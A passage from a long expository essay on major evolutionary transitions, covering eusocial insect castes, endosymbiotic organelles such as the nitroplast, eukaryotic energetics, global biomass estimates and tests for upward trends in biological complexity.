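Boomsma and Gawne argue that once a lineage evolves a lifelong worker caste, it does not go back. As long as helpers can mate and raise young of both sexes, they will do so when they get the chance, and the lineage can return to simpler social arrangements. Once every colony member develops as either a queen or a worker for life, the two castes evolve to fit each other and neither can live alone. Boomsma and Gawne know of no lineage that has returned from this stage to having helpers that can still breed. Some lineages have lost a caste, but these were usually parasites that exploit other colonies.

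On this view, most societies of flexible helpers are not on their way to becoming superorganisms. Superorganisms did have eusocial ancestors, which lived in small families where offspring helped their parents and, on Boomsma and Gawne's account, the parents mated for life. But a society can become large and elaborate without becoming a superorganism. Some tropical relatives of paper wasps start new colonies in swarms. These colonies can be very large and last for years, yet most or all of their members lack a permanent caste. Boomsma and Gawne compare the difference between such societies and superorganisms to the difference between slime moulds and animals with complex bodies.

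Unlike West and colleagues, they also reject conflict as a test for superorganisms. Honeybee workers kill their brothers and young queens kill their rivals, but the workers still cannot mate. *Melipona* bees therefore qualify as superorganisms, although West and colleagues exclude them because so many females try to become queens. Including *Melipona* doesn't change the number of origins, because it belongs to the corbiculate bees, a group already counted because it includes the honeybee.

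### The case for a continuum

Sherman, Lacey and colleagues (1995), in *The eusociality continuum*, took the opposite approach. They thought any cut-off would be arbitrary and proposed placing all animals with helpers on one scale, from woodpeckers to honeybees. The scale measures how unequally members of a group share reproduction over their lifetimes. For a group with *h* helpers that never breed and *b* breeders, the index is

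*S* = (*h* + *b* × *v*) / (*h* + *b*)

where *v* measures inequality among the breeders themselves. It is 0 if they have equal numbers of offspring and 1 if one of them has all the offspring. Take five females, three of which never breed, while the other two produce three quarters and one quarter of the young. Then *v* is 0.25 and *S* is 0.7. A colony with one queen and workers that never breed scores 1, however many workers it has.

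Sherman and colleagues expected lions and acorn woodpeckers to score low, naked mole-rats, paper wasps and many bumblebees to fall in the middle, and honeybees and leaf-cutter ants to come near the top. They expected insects and vertebrates to overlap. These were predictions, because few studies had followed the lifetime reproduction of whole groups.

A common scale is useful for comparing birds with wasps and avoids treating insects as a separate case, but quite different societies can get the same score. Madeleine Beekman and colleagues pointed out in a 2006 paper, which Boomsma and Gawne quote, that a group may have a single breeder because she bullies the others or because the others have bodies specialised for work. Sherman and colleagues put the social aphids near the top of the scale with the honeybees, although only the honeybee queen needs her helpers to reproduce. The scale does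 not measure this dependence, which a transition in individuality requires.

Reversals also give some support to the idea of a threshold. *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* reports that sweat bees evolved eusociality three times and lost it as many as twelve times. Losses can outnumber origins because many descendants of one eusocial ancestor can lose the trait separately. *Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction* (2014) gives a rougher estimate of at least nine losses among all bees, nearly twice the number of origins. But ants, termites, corbiculate bees and vespid wasps have never returned to solitary life.

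But the vespid wasps include the paper wasps, which have no lifelong worker caste, so something else can keep a lineage social. Age may be part of the explanation, since the groups with no losses have all been social for more than 65 million years, and sweat bees for less than half as long. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* finds 17 gains of worker sterility among ants and 20 losses. None of these changes returned ants to solitary life, but the losses show that the division between queens and workers can partly reverse. We can still use the threshold to count transitions, though "irreversible" describes colony life itself more safely than each trait that goes with it.

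### Out of how many?

About 2 per cent of known insect species are eusocial, by Wilson's figure. That percentage is a poor measure of how often eusociality evolves, because it mostly reflects how many species a few old lineages later produced. All living ant species, for example, descend from a single origin of eusociality.

Origins can also be counted per family. Joshi and Wiens used 874 families of insects and their closest six-legged relatives. The 16 origins on the broad definition therefore come to about 1.8 per hundred families, and the six origins of superorganisms to about 0.7. The share of families in which eusociality arose is lower than 1.8 per cent, because a single family, the sweat bees, accounts for three of the origins. As with the 119 groups of eukaryotes, the result also depends on how taxonomists define the groups.

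Eusociality has evolved at a much higher rate in some groups than others. Wilson's seven origins occurred among 50,000 to 60,000 known species of stinging wasps, bees and ants, or about one for every 7,000 to 9,000 living species. None occurred among 5,000 species of sawflies and horntails or more than 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their allies. Parasitoids generally lay eggs on one victim after another, whereas many stinging species build a nest and bring food to it, which gives helpers something to guard.

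Living in groups is far more common than having castes. Many of the roughly 4,000 other species of aphids and their close relatives, and of the 5,000 species of thrips, live in groups without dividing the work. Wolves, jackals, mongooses and many birds have helpers at the den or nest. Carpenter bees and their relatives are a particularly good test of how often group living leads to castes, because their ancestors were already social in the middle of the Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago. True worker castes have evolved among them only twice since then, according to *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*.

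## How often have different species merged into one organism?

Biologists know of four cases in which a bacterium living inside another cell became an organelle, a permanent working part of that cell. Two happened more than 1.5 billion years ago and produced the mitochondrion and the plastid, the compartment in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. The other two happened around 100 million years ago, one in an amoeba and one in a marine alga. Whole algae have also become organelles of other cells more than once. But many partnerships between species have lasted for millions of years without the partners merging into one organism.

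Mergers between species need their own count because the partners are not relatives, so kinship gives neither a reason to help the other. West and colleagues describe two arrangements that can still make cooperation worthwhile. In one, the symbiont (the partner living in or on a host) passes from parent to offspring, so it does well only when its host reproduces. In the other, the host rewards useful partners and punishes useless ones. For example, legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and squid that use glowing bacteria as camouflage get rid of those that don't glow.

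### From bacterium to organelle

The process starts when one organism gets inside another. *Plant plastids* sets out the usual account of the plastid's origin, in which a larger cell engulfed a photosynthetic cyanobacterium, the way many single-celled creatures take in food. In one variant, a relative of the bacterium that causes chlamydia entered at the same time and later disappeared.

The partners then exchange products. The alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a cyanobacterium that converts nitrogen gas into a form living things can use. The cyanobacterium does this during the day and quickly passes the nitrogen to the alga, which supplies carbon compounds in return.

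Life inside a cell also makes many of the bacterium's genes unnecessary. Mutations that would kill a free-living bacterium do little harm if the host provides what is missing, and small, isolated populations lose other genes by chance. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of these bacteria have 200 or fewer protein-coding genes left.

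Some of the lost genes move to the host's nucleus, as hundreds did from the ancestors of mitochondria and plastids. A mitochondrion's own genome now codes for at most 66 proteins and a plastid's for at most 240. The organelle has to import the rest, which is difficult because the machinery bacteria use to export proteins through their membranes can't run in reverse. The host therefore has to evolve an import system, which usually marks the proteins with a short string of amino acids that directs them to the organelle. Most biologists classify a resident bacterium as an organelle once it imports proteins from its host. The host and its partner also come to divide in step, so that each daughter cell inherits the partner.

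These steps can happen in different orders. Sørensen and colleagues think it plausible that the host begins by sending the bacterium a few proteins that control it. If one of these can replace a bacterial protein, the bacterium can lose its gene for that protein and will then depend on the host's version. Once a general import route exists, hundreds of other proteins can use it. Gene transfer from the bacterium to the host may contribute little or nothing. In the amoeba *Paulinella*, about 60 genes in the nucleus came from the organelle's ancestor and about 170 from other bacteria. In *Braarudosphaera*, researchers have found none from the organelle.

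Protein import can even begin before a merger is permanent. *Transient molecular chimerism for exploiting xenogeneic organelles* describes a single-celled predator, *Rapaza viridis*, that takes chloroplasts from the algae it eats and uses them for a while. It sends its own proteins into them, and disabling the gene for one of these proteins impaired photosynthesis. *Rapaza* has to set up the import system again each time it takes new chloroplasts.

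### Four organelles, and some near misses

*Living together*, a review by Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026), counts four mergers of different species into one organism. The mitochondrion arose once, before the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. The plastid arose later from a different bacterium, and the branch that acquired it now has 450,000 to 500,000 species, including all land plants.

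*Paulinella* also acquired an organelle by merging with a cyanobacterium, of a different kind, 90 to 140 million years ago. The organelle has lost about two thirds of its original genes and imports hundreds of proteins. This merger has not led to nearly as many new species as the earlier one.

The most recent addition to the list is the nitrogen-fixing compartment in the alga *Braarudosphaera*. Jonathan Zehr, a marine scientist, found a short DNA sequence from it in Pacific seawater in 1998, and for years biologists thought it was a bacterium living inside the alga. In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024) argued that it had become an organelle, which they named the nitroplast.

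Their main evidence was that X-ray images of cells at different stages showed the nitroplast dividing in coordination with the alga's other organelles, and that many of its proteins came from genes in the alga's nucleus. According to the Advanced Light Source, the Berkeley facility where the team took the images, the alga makes around half of the proteins the nitroplast needs. Sørensen and colleagues report more than 350 imported proteins, and found that 62 per cent of the host proteins concentrated in the nitroplast carry the same kind of address label. Earlier work had found that the ratio of the nitroplast's size to the host's is similar across different forms of the alga.

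In *Science News*, Buehler quotes Oliver Caspari, a molecular biologist outside the team, calling protein import "the smoking gun". The evidence for close integration is strong, but the alga can lose its nitroplast in culture if it gets nitrogen compounds from another source. It therefore doesn't strictly need its partner to reproduce, though it would probably do badly without one in parts of the ocean where nitrogen is scarce. By West and colleagues' test of mutual dependence, the merger is incomplete. The social aphids fail the test in the same way.

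Diatoms of the genus *Epithemia* contain nitrogen-fixing compartments, called diazoplasts, that descend from close relatives of the nitroplast's ancestor. In *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis*, Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues (2025) compared two distantly related species, one freshwater and one marine. Both had kept the diazoplast since their common ancestor acquired it, less than 35 million years ago. Yet the researchers found only six host proteins in the diazoplasts of one species, and no working diazoplast genes that had moved to the nucleus in either. They conclude that a partner can be a lasting part of a cell with little genetic integration.

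The table compares the four organelles with three partners that most biologists still call endosymbionts. The figures come from Sørensen and colleagues, except the diazoplast's protein and gene counts, which come from Frail and colleagues.

| Partner and host | Age of the partnership (years) | Host proteins found in or on the partner | Genes moved from partner to nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion, in eukaryotes | More than 1.5 billion | Hundreds or more | Hundreds |
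| Plastid, in plants and algae | More than 1.5 billion | Hundreds or more | Hundreds |
| Photosynthetic organelle, in *Paulinella* | 90 to 140 million | Hundreds | About 60 |
| Nitroplast, in *Braarudosphaera* | About 91 million | More than 350 | None found |
| Diazoplast, in *Epithemia* | 12 to 35 million | 6 | None that work |
| *Kinetoplastibacterium*, in single-celled organisms that live in insects' guts | 40 to 120 million | 7 | At least 1 |
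| *Buchnera*, in aphids | More than 100 million | 1 | None that work |

*Buchnera* supplies aphids with amino acids that they can't get from plant sap. West and colleagues count this partnership as a full transition in individuality, because neither partner can live without the other and the bacterium can spread only by helping its host reproduce. On that test, there have clearly been more than four mergers. The protein test may also be missing some mergers. Sørensen and colleagues describe a mealybug with one bacterium living inside another. Researchers found an insect protein in the inner bacterium, and the protein had to cross five membranes to get there. They think a general import system probably exists there too, so four is best treated as a minimum.

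Even an old and close partnership can end. Many weevils depend on *Nardonella*, a bacterium with only about 200 genes that provides an amino acid they need to build their hard outer covering. It has lived in weevils for over 100 million years, but cereal weevils replaced it with a different bacterium about 20 million years ago.

The ages of the four organelles also suggest that there were other mergers biologists don't know about. Two mergers in the last 140 million years average one every 70 million. At that rate, about 21 would have occurred in 1.5 billion years, but biologists know of only two older ones. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, and measuring from the older of the two may overstate it. Still, small groups such as *Paulinella* could easily have arisen and died out earlier without leaving a trace.

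### Algae inside other cells

Plastids have spread much more often than they have originated. In a secondary endosymbiosis, a eukaryotic cell takes in a red or green alga that has a plastid, and the alga shrinks to little more than the plastid. Karnkowska and colleagues write that multiple groups acquired plastids independently in this way. The resulting organisms include diatoms, euglenids and many dinoflagellates, all important in the plankton or in fresh water. *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* describes a third round, in which the captured alga had got its plastid from another alga.

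The exact number of these captures is unsettled, but there must have been at least two, because some of the captured algae were red and others green. West and colleagues count the captures as transitions in individuality because the hosts cannot survive without their plastids and there seems to be little conflict between the partners.

The secondary cases shouldn't simply be counted together with the first four. The captured alga already had a photosynthetic bacterium working as an organelle, and its nucleus held many of the necessary genes. The new host still had to bring the alga under control and route proteins through extra membranes. But as with the fungi that repeatedly evolved complex bodies, these are repeats in lineages that had inherited much of what they needed.

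### The partnerships that never merged

Most partnerships between species have not merged the partners into one organism. Reef corals keep algae in their cells, and lichens are fungi that live with algae or cyanobacteria, but neither partnership has become a single organism in the way a plant cell and its plastids have. West and colleagues don't count gut bacteria and their hosts as a single organism either, because there is too much conflict between them and they depend on each other too little. Among single-celled eukaryotes alone, Karnkowska and colleagues report resident microbes in nearly all the major lineages. Many of these microbes seem to bring their hosts little or no benefit.

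A host can closely control its partners without merging with them, as legumes do with the bacteria in their roots. This partnership is about 65 million years old. Some legumes dose the bacteria with small proteins, of which the clover-like *Medicago truncatula* has around 700 kinds. The bacteria swell, lose the ability to reproduce and become what Sørensen and colleagues call "tiny N₂-fixing factories". But the seeds contain no bacteria, so every new plant has to get its own from the soil. The bacteria must therefore remain able to live there, and they keep genomes several times larger than the nitroplast's.

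Roberta Fisher's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (also the title of a 1995 book), compared bacterial symbioses across the tree of life. She found that how much a symbiont helps its host depends on environmental factors and on how it gets from one host to the next. Symbionts that pass from parent to offspring share their host's interest in reproducing, while those that move between unrelated hosts can do well even if they help less than would be best for the host.

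Inheritance from the parent also makes gene loss possible, since a bacterium that never has to live outside its host can lose the genes it would need there. All four organelles pass from a cell to its daughters. But inheritance alone is not enough to merge two species into one organism. Many insects inherit *Wolbachia* only through their mothers, and these bacteria have evolved ways to bias the sex ratio of their hosts' offspring, which helps the bacteria spread at the host's expense. *Buchnera* has passed from mother to offspring for over 100 million years, yet there is no sign that it imports host proteins on a large scale.

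Related hosts can also differ in how they acquire their partners. Karnkowska and colleagues describe one order of ciliates (single-celled creatures covered in tiny hairs) that mostly inherit their methane-producing partners, at least over short evolutionary periods. Ciliates of the genus *Euplotes* mostly acquire their partners from elsewhere and often replace them. A useful base rate would be the share of inherited partnerships that became organelles. Nobody can calculate it yet, because biologists don't know how common such partnerships are in many groups. Four organelles from 1,000 inherited partnerships would be 0.4 per cent, but the true number of partnerships over the history of life was probably far higher.

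### Did the eukaryotic cell need an energy breakthrough?

Every animal, plant and fungus descends from the cell that acquired the mitochondrion. In *The energetics of genome complexity*, Lane and Martin (2010) argue that this merger removed an energy limit that had kept bacteria simple for four billion years. Copying DNA takes about 2 per cent of a growing microbe's energy, but making the proteins that genes encode takes about 75 per cent, so a bacterium with ten times as many genes would need close to ten times as much energy.

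Lane and Martin compare the power available to each gene. Their average bacterium runs on 0.49 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and has about 5,000 genes. Their average protozoan, a single-celled eukaryote, runs on 2,286 picowatts and has about 20,000. This gives

bacterium: 0.49 / 5,000 ≈ 0.0001 picowatts per gene

protozoan: 2,286 / 20,000 ≈ 0.11 picowatts per gene,

a gap of about 1,200 times. The protozoan's advantage comes from its size, because gram for gram the bacterium uses energy about three times as fast.

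Lane and Martin argue that a bacterium can't close the gap simply by growing. Bacteria generate energy across their outer membrane, and as a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. They calculate that if a bacterium had fifty times the normal radius and as many genes as the protozoan, each of its genes would have about 200,000 times less power than each of the protozoan's.

This figure also assumes that the enlarged bacterium couldn't generate energy across its whole surface, which would be 2,500 times the original. If it could, its total power would be about half the protozoan's. Lane and Martin rule this out because they think each stretch of membrane needs certain genes close by to regulate it. Mitochondria have kept a small set of these genes, while a giant bacterium has to spread copies of its whole genome along its membrane. The giant bacterium *Epulopiscium*, which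 grows to over half a millimetre, can have 600,000 copies. *Thiomargarita*, another giant, has about 1,000 times the total power of an average bacterium but no more power per gene.

In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Lynch and Marinov (2017) reject the idea of an energy breakthrough. They measure the energy needed to build a cell in molecules of ATP, the fuel that all cells use. For a cell with a volume of *V* cubic micrometres, the cost of growth in billions of ATP molecules is about

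27 × *V*^0.97

A cell with 1,000 times the volume takes about 810 times as much energy to build. Bacteria and eukaryotes fall on the same curve relating energy to volume, with no jump where mitochondria appear.

Lynch and Marinov also doubt that bacteria are short of membrane for making ATP. The enzyme that makes ATP covers only about 1 per cent of the cell membrane in the bacteria they examined. In eukaryotes, the total outer surface area of the mitochondria is at most five times that of the cell, and is often smaller than the cell's. Building the mitochondrial membranes alone also takes about 15 per cent of the energy a eukaryotic cell uses to grow.

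Both sets of figures can be right, because Lane and Martin divide a cell's energy by its number of genes, whereas Lynch and Marinov relate it to the cell's volume. Eukaryotes do have more energy available per gene, since their cells are much bigger than bacteria but have only a few times as many genes. But if membrane area doesn't limit a cell's energy supply, this advantage comes from size and doesn't require mitochondria. Lynch and Marinov make the stronger case about membranes, but they don't explain why the giant bacteria remained so simple.

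The disagreement has continued. Lane (2017), in *Origin of the Eukaryotic Cell*, puts more weight on the energy the host saved. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, so the host got the power of many bacteria without having to maintain thousands of complete bacterial genomes. Karnkowska and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that mitochondria "fundamentally reshaped cellular bioenergetics", though they also say biologists still debate how many partners took part in the origin of the eukaryotic cell, and in what order.

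In *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, Booth and Doolittle (2015) question whether the origin of eukaryotes was so exceptional. They argue that the usual claims about its uniqueness lack rigorous statistical support, and that new discoveries are weakening the case for a long series of unlikely steps. Lane and Martin themselves list bacteria that have internal membranes, straight chromosomes, giant cells or other bacteria living inside them. They see these as false starts that ran into the energy limit, but the same list could mean that the ingredients of a eukaryotic cell were fairly common, though that leaves open whether the single origin of eukaryotes makes it improbable.

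Bacteria have become a cell's energy supplier at least one other time. *Azoamicus*, which lives in ciliates in oxygen-poor water, makes ATP for its host using nitrate instead of oxygen. But its hosts were already eukaryotes, so this case doesn't show whether a simpler cell could have become complex without such a partner.

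## Did higher-level individuals take over from simpler life?

Multicellular organisms appear to make up most of the world's living matter by weight, except in the sea. But biologists often remark that most life stayed unicellular, despite all the bodies, colonies and compound cells that evolved, and this is true by number of individuals and by number of major lineages.

### Counting individuals and lineages

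Single-celled microbes far outnumber multicellular animals such as arthropods, the group that includes insects, mites and spiders. Kallmeyer, Pockalny and colleagues (2012), in *Global distribution of microbial abundance and biomass in subseafloor sediment*, estimate that the world has roughly 1 to 3 × 10^30 bacteria and archaea. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the soil holds about 10^19 arthropods. There are therefore roughly 100 to 300 billion microbes for every soil arthropod.

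But counting individuals favours single cells, because a transition turns many individuals into one. If a trillion free-living cells were replaced by one body of a trillion cells, the amount of living matter would stay the same, but the number of individuals would fall from a trillion to one. Single cells would therefore far outnumber bodies even if bodies had replaced most of them.

The remark also holds for major lineages, which are a better test. In the survey of 119 groups of eukaryotes, 83 have only single-celled members, and neither bacteria nor archaea ever produced a complex body. The remark does not hold for named species. More than 80 per cent of the eukaryotic species that biologists have described are invertebrates, according to Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*. That figure is high partly because beetles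 are much easier to find and tell apart than amoebae.

### Weighing them

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of carbon in every kingdom of life. The total is about 550 gigatonnes (billions of tonnes), of which plants hold about 450 and bacteria about 70. The last column below excludes plant stems and trunks, and microbes that live deep underground or below the seafloor.

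| Group | Carbon (gigatonnes) | Uncertainty | Without stems, trunks and deep-living microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold | About 150 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold | About 9 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold | 12 |
| Archaea | 7 | 13-fold | About 1 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes) | 4 | 4-fold | 4 |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold | 2 |

A tenfold uncertainty means bacteria could hold anything from 7 to 700 gigatonnes, and the top of that range is well above the figure for plants. To see how much this matters, Bar-On and colleagues repeatedly drew a random value for each group from its likely range. Plants came out heavier than bacteria in about 90 per cent of the draws. Their lead was once larger, because people have roughly halved the world's plant mass since civilisation began.

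An estimate from twenty years earlier was much more favourable to microbes. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998), in *Prokaryotes*, estimated that bacteria and archaea held 350 to 550 gigatonnes of carbon, or 60 to 100 per cent as much as plants. More than half of this carbon, 303 gigatonnes, lay in sediment under the seafloor. According to Kallmeyer and colleagues, Whitman's team reached that figure by assuming that the whole ocean floor resembled the average of six Pacific sites.

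Kallmeyer's team added samples from the middle of the North and South Pacific, where little food sinks to the bottom and cells are several orders of magnitude scarcer. They worked with 34 sites, having dropped 23 others where cell numbers did not fall steadily with depth. The rate at which sediment builds up and the distance from land together explained 85 per cent of the variation in cell numbers one metre down. The team then used world maps of both to estimate the numbers everywhere else. They also judged that each cell contains much less carbon, measured here in femtograms (a million billion femtograms make a gram). The two estimates are:

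1998: 35.5 × 10^29 cells × 86 femtograms ≈ 300 gigatonnes

2012: 2.9 × 10^29 cells × 14 femtograms ≈ 4 gigatonnes.

There were about twelve times fewer cells than Whitman and colleagues had thought, and each weighed about six times less.

Most of the bacterial carbon that remains, about 60 gigatonnes, is in rock and groundwater deep under the land, where the evidence is poorest. Researchers can count the cells floating in groundwater, but most cells cling to the rock. In one aquifer that Whitman and colleagues used, only 0.058 per cent of the cells were floating, so they multiplied the count of floating cells by about 1,700 to get the total. Bar-On and colleagues name this ratio as a major source of uncertainty in their figure for bacteria, and better sampling could change that figure a great deal.

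### Does wood count?

About 70 per cent of plant mass is stems and trunks. These are mostly wood, and wood is mostly cell wall, which supports the plant but does little else. Whitman and colleagues thought that a fairer comparison would use protoplasm, the living contents of cells, and that microbes probably have far more of it than plants do.

Like wood, most bacterial mass does little. About 90 per cent of it belongs to cells deep underground or under the seafloor, which take between several months and thousands of years to replace themselves. Plants still hold over 80 per cent of the mass that remains after excluding both stems and deep cells, as the table does. In the comparison least favourable to plants, which excludes only the stems, they lead by 150 gigatonnes to 77, but that lead is uncertain because the microbial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The 150 gigatonnes also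 includes a good deal of cell wall in leaves and roots, so the plants' protoplasm weighs less than that.

Nitrogen may be a better guide to living contents, because proteins are rich in it and wood has very little. Whitman and colleagues calculated that bacteria and archaea held about ten times as much nitrogen as plants. They assumed 0.24 grams of nitrogen for each gram of microbial carbon. Applied to the newer total, their ratio gives

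77 × 0.24 ≈ 18 gigatonnes of nitrogen,

against the 10 gigatonnes that they worked out for plants. So microbes may still be ahead on this measure, though by a factor of about two. The claim that multicellular life outweighs single cells is secure for total carbon, probable for leaves and roots, and doubtful for the working contents of cells.

### Land and sea

Almost all of the plants' lead in biomass comes from the land, which holds about 470 gigatonnes of living carbon. The ocean covers 71 per cent of the planet but holds only about 6 gigatonnes. Microbes make up roughly 70 per cent of marine biomass, and most of the rest is fish and arthropods such as krill. Life in the ocean is therefore still mostly single-celled, by weight as well as by number.

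Yet photosynthesis produces about as much new living matter in the sea as on land. Land holds more of it at any one time because it lasts longer there. A tree stores carbon in its trunk for decades or centuries, while the drifting cells that do most of the photosynthesis at sea live for days before something eats them. About 1 gigatonne of marine producers can support 5 gigatonnes of consumers only because the producers replace themselves so fast. Single cells would account for about half of the world's total if we measured yearly production instead of standing weight.

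Large organisms and single cells have not driven each other out. *The sizes of life* sorts the world's biomass by organism size and finds two peaks, one mainly of bacteria and archaea weighing about 10^-15 grams each and the other mainly of plants weighing about ten tonnes each. Between them, from 10^-11 to 10^-2 grams, each size class has about a tenth as much biomass as those at the peaks, or less. Trees grew large where bacteria already lived, and bacteria still live in the soil around their roots. The plants' 450 gigatonnes are also divided among an enormous number of individuals that compete for light and water, so a kingdom can dominate by weight without any single individual doing so.

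### Ants and termites

Wilson wrote in 2008 that the 2 per cent of insect species that are eusocial make up most of the world's insect biomass. In one patch of Amazonian rainforest near Manaus, Brazil, they made up more than three quarters of the insect biomass.

Newer global figures support him on soil insects, and less clearly on insects as a whole. Rosenberg and colleagues compiled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimate that arthropods in soil and leaf litter have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes. Termites make up about 40 per cent of this and ants about 10 per cent, though together they come to about 55 per cent before rounding. All insects together make up about two thirds of the total, so ants and termites account for around four fifths of the insects in the soil by weight.

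The insects above ground are harder to weigh. Rosenberg and colleagues put all above-ground arthropods at about 50 million tonnes but think the true figure could be as high as 200 million, partly because the usual methods miss many caterpillars. Suppose, as a hard test for Wilson, that all of these are insects and none are eusocial. The share of ants and termites in the world's insect biomass is then

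110 / (133 + 50) ≈ 60 per cent, or

110 / (133 + 200) ≈ 33 per cent,

where 110 is the weight of soil ants and termites and 133 the weight of all soil insects, in millions of tonnes. Ants that live in trees would raise both figures. Wilson's "most" is therefore likely but not certain, and even the lower figure is remarkable for so few species.

Estimates of the weight of the world's ants used to vary widely. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) traces the first published estimate of the number of ants to a 1983 children's book that did not explain its calculations. Later researchers started from a guess at the number of insects on Earth, which extrapolated from insect densities in south-eastern England to all the world's land. They assumed that 1 or 10 per cent of those insects were ants and got weights of between 5 and 100 million tonnes of carbon.

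Schultheiss and colleagues instead used 489 studies that had sampled ants in standard ways. They estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants (2 × 10^16), containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is more carbon than in all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth as much as in all people. Rosenberg's team estimated the dry weight of ground-living ants at 25 million tonnes. About half of dry weight is carbon, so the two estimates are nearly the same.

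Both estimates may be too low. Schultheiss and colleagues had to leave out ants that live entirely underground, and Fayle and Klimes point out that insecticide fog released from the ground misses much of the treetops. At one site, fogging from the ground yielded 40 ants per square metre, while fogging at every height yielded 806. However, ant specialists probably prefer to work in undisturbed places, where ants are more common, which would bias the estimates upward.

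Social insects also dominate some places much more than others. Tropical moist forests and tropical savannas cover 38 per cent of the land where ants live but have 61 per cent of the ants that forage on the ground. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* reports that in a Florida forest, ants weighed over ten times as much as the other invertebrates sampled there, excluding termites. The study's Connecticut site had no termites.

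Colonies are no more dominant by number than other higher-level individuals. Over 95 per cent of soil arthropods are mites and springtails, while ants account for about half of one per cent. Even by weight, ants and termites together make up only about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things. They became the leading insects of warm soils without replacing the rest of life.

### Rare to arise, and only sometimes successful

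Biomass measures how far a kind of individual has spread, not how often it arose. Land plants hold about four fifths of the world's living carbon, yet they descend from one of at least 45 eukaryotic lineages that became multicellular. If land plants had arisen twice, their total biomass could still be the same.

Wilson attributes the success of eusocial insects to competition. Organised groups beat solitary insects in contests over resources, and large groups beat small ones of the same species. Ants and termites have accordingly taken over the parts of the land that last longest and are easiest to defend. His explanation fits them well, but it can't be a full explanation, because most eusocial lineages never became abundant. Eusocial thrips, shrimps and mole-rats are minor groups. Honeybees are superorganisms by the strictest definition, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the world's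 100 million or so managed hives contain only about 60,000 tonnes of bees by dry weight, about 1/400 of the total for ants.

Ants and termites make up nearly all the weight of eusocial insects, but each group had a single origin, so together they account for only two of the 16 origins in the broadest recent count. Multicellular lineages are just as uneven. A typical one is an obscure group of algae or slime moulds, and an average that included the land plants would badly misrepresent it.

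Success can also come long after the transition. *Phylogeny of Termites Inferred from Mitogenomic Data with a Large Taxon Sampling* dates the first termites to about 140 to 150 million years ago, at the recent end of the range from other studies. Termites make up less than 1 per cent of fossils from the Cretaceous and the period just after it, and 5 to 10 per cent by the Miocene, which began 23 million years ago. So they had lived in colonies for over 100 million years before they became common.

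The increase came mainly from one family, the Termitidae, which now includes over 80 per cent of termite species. These are the higher termites, the only termites that Boomsma and Gawne accept as superorganisms, so a stricter division between workers and breeders may have helped. But the same study links the spread of termites to a warm period and later to the expansion of grasslands, which gave them more to eat. Because there is only one case to study, nobody can separate the effect of colony organization from that of the spreading grasslands.

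The known cases are also survivors, so even this uneven record probably makes transitions look more successful than they were.

### Passive and driven trends

Even if most origins led to little, evolution might still tend to move lineages towards higher levels. The highest level that any organism has reached has certainly risen. *The hierarchical structure of organisms* (McShea, 2001) measured this rise with a scale of levels and sublevels. An organism's level reflects how many layers of individuals are nested inside it, and its sublevel reflects how far the top layer has itself become an individual. A loose colony of animals and a tightly integrated one would therefore have the same level but different sublevels.

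On this scale, the maximum rose from the Archean, which ended 2.5 billion years ago, until early in the present eon, which began about 540 million years ago. On one reading of the fossils, lineages reached almost all the sublevels in order, and the time between them may have shortened. McShea calls both findings tentative because gaps in the fossil record could have produced them.

The highest level that life has reached can rise even if evolution does not favour higher levels. In what biologists call a driven trend, lineages are more likely to move up than down, so most of them rise over time. A passive trend needs no such bias. Life started with single cells that contained no other individuals, and no lineage can go lower than that. If lineages then move up and down at random, some will end up higher, so the maximum rises while many lineages stay near the bottom. The palaeontologist Stephen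 Jay Gould popularised this argument in his 1996 book *Full House*.

The survival of so many bacteria fits a passive trend, but it would also fit a weak upward drive that has had too little time to work. Biomass doesn't distinguish between the two either, because the weight of plants reflects how far one lineage spread, not how many lineages moved to a higher level. The direct test is whether increases are more likely than decreases across many separate changes in many lineages.

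### Testing for an upward bias

There have been too few major transitions for a statistical test, so Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, used what they call minor transitions, which are changes in how far the top level of an organism or colony has become an individual. They found published family trees for groups across the tree of life in which such changes had occurred, then tested whether increases and decreases happened at the same rate.

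They used two methods that infer the past from living species. One of them, parsimony, assigns a state to each ancestor so that the whole tree has as few changes as possible. For instance, if one solitary species is deep inside a branch of colonial ones, the simplest history is a single loss of colonial life. The researcher can then compare the numbers of gains and losses, allowing for the fact that a group with mostly colonial ancestors had more opportunities to lose colonial life than to gain it.

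Maximum likelihood considers all the possible histories and asks which rates of change would make the living species most probable. The researcher fits one model with a single rate for both directions and another with separate rates for increases and decreases. The second always fits at least as well, because it has an extra number to adjust, so it has to fit clearly better before anyone should prefer it. In a common version of the test, the separate rates win if

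2 × (ln *L*₂ − ln *L*₁) > 3.84

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the probabilities of the data under the model with one rate and the model with two. If the rates were really equal, the difference would be this large only about 5 per cent of the time.

Most of the analyses "failed to reject" equal rates of increase and decrease, and several groups showed a downward bias. Marcot and McShea conclude that this kind of complexity has no strong tendency to increase.

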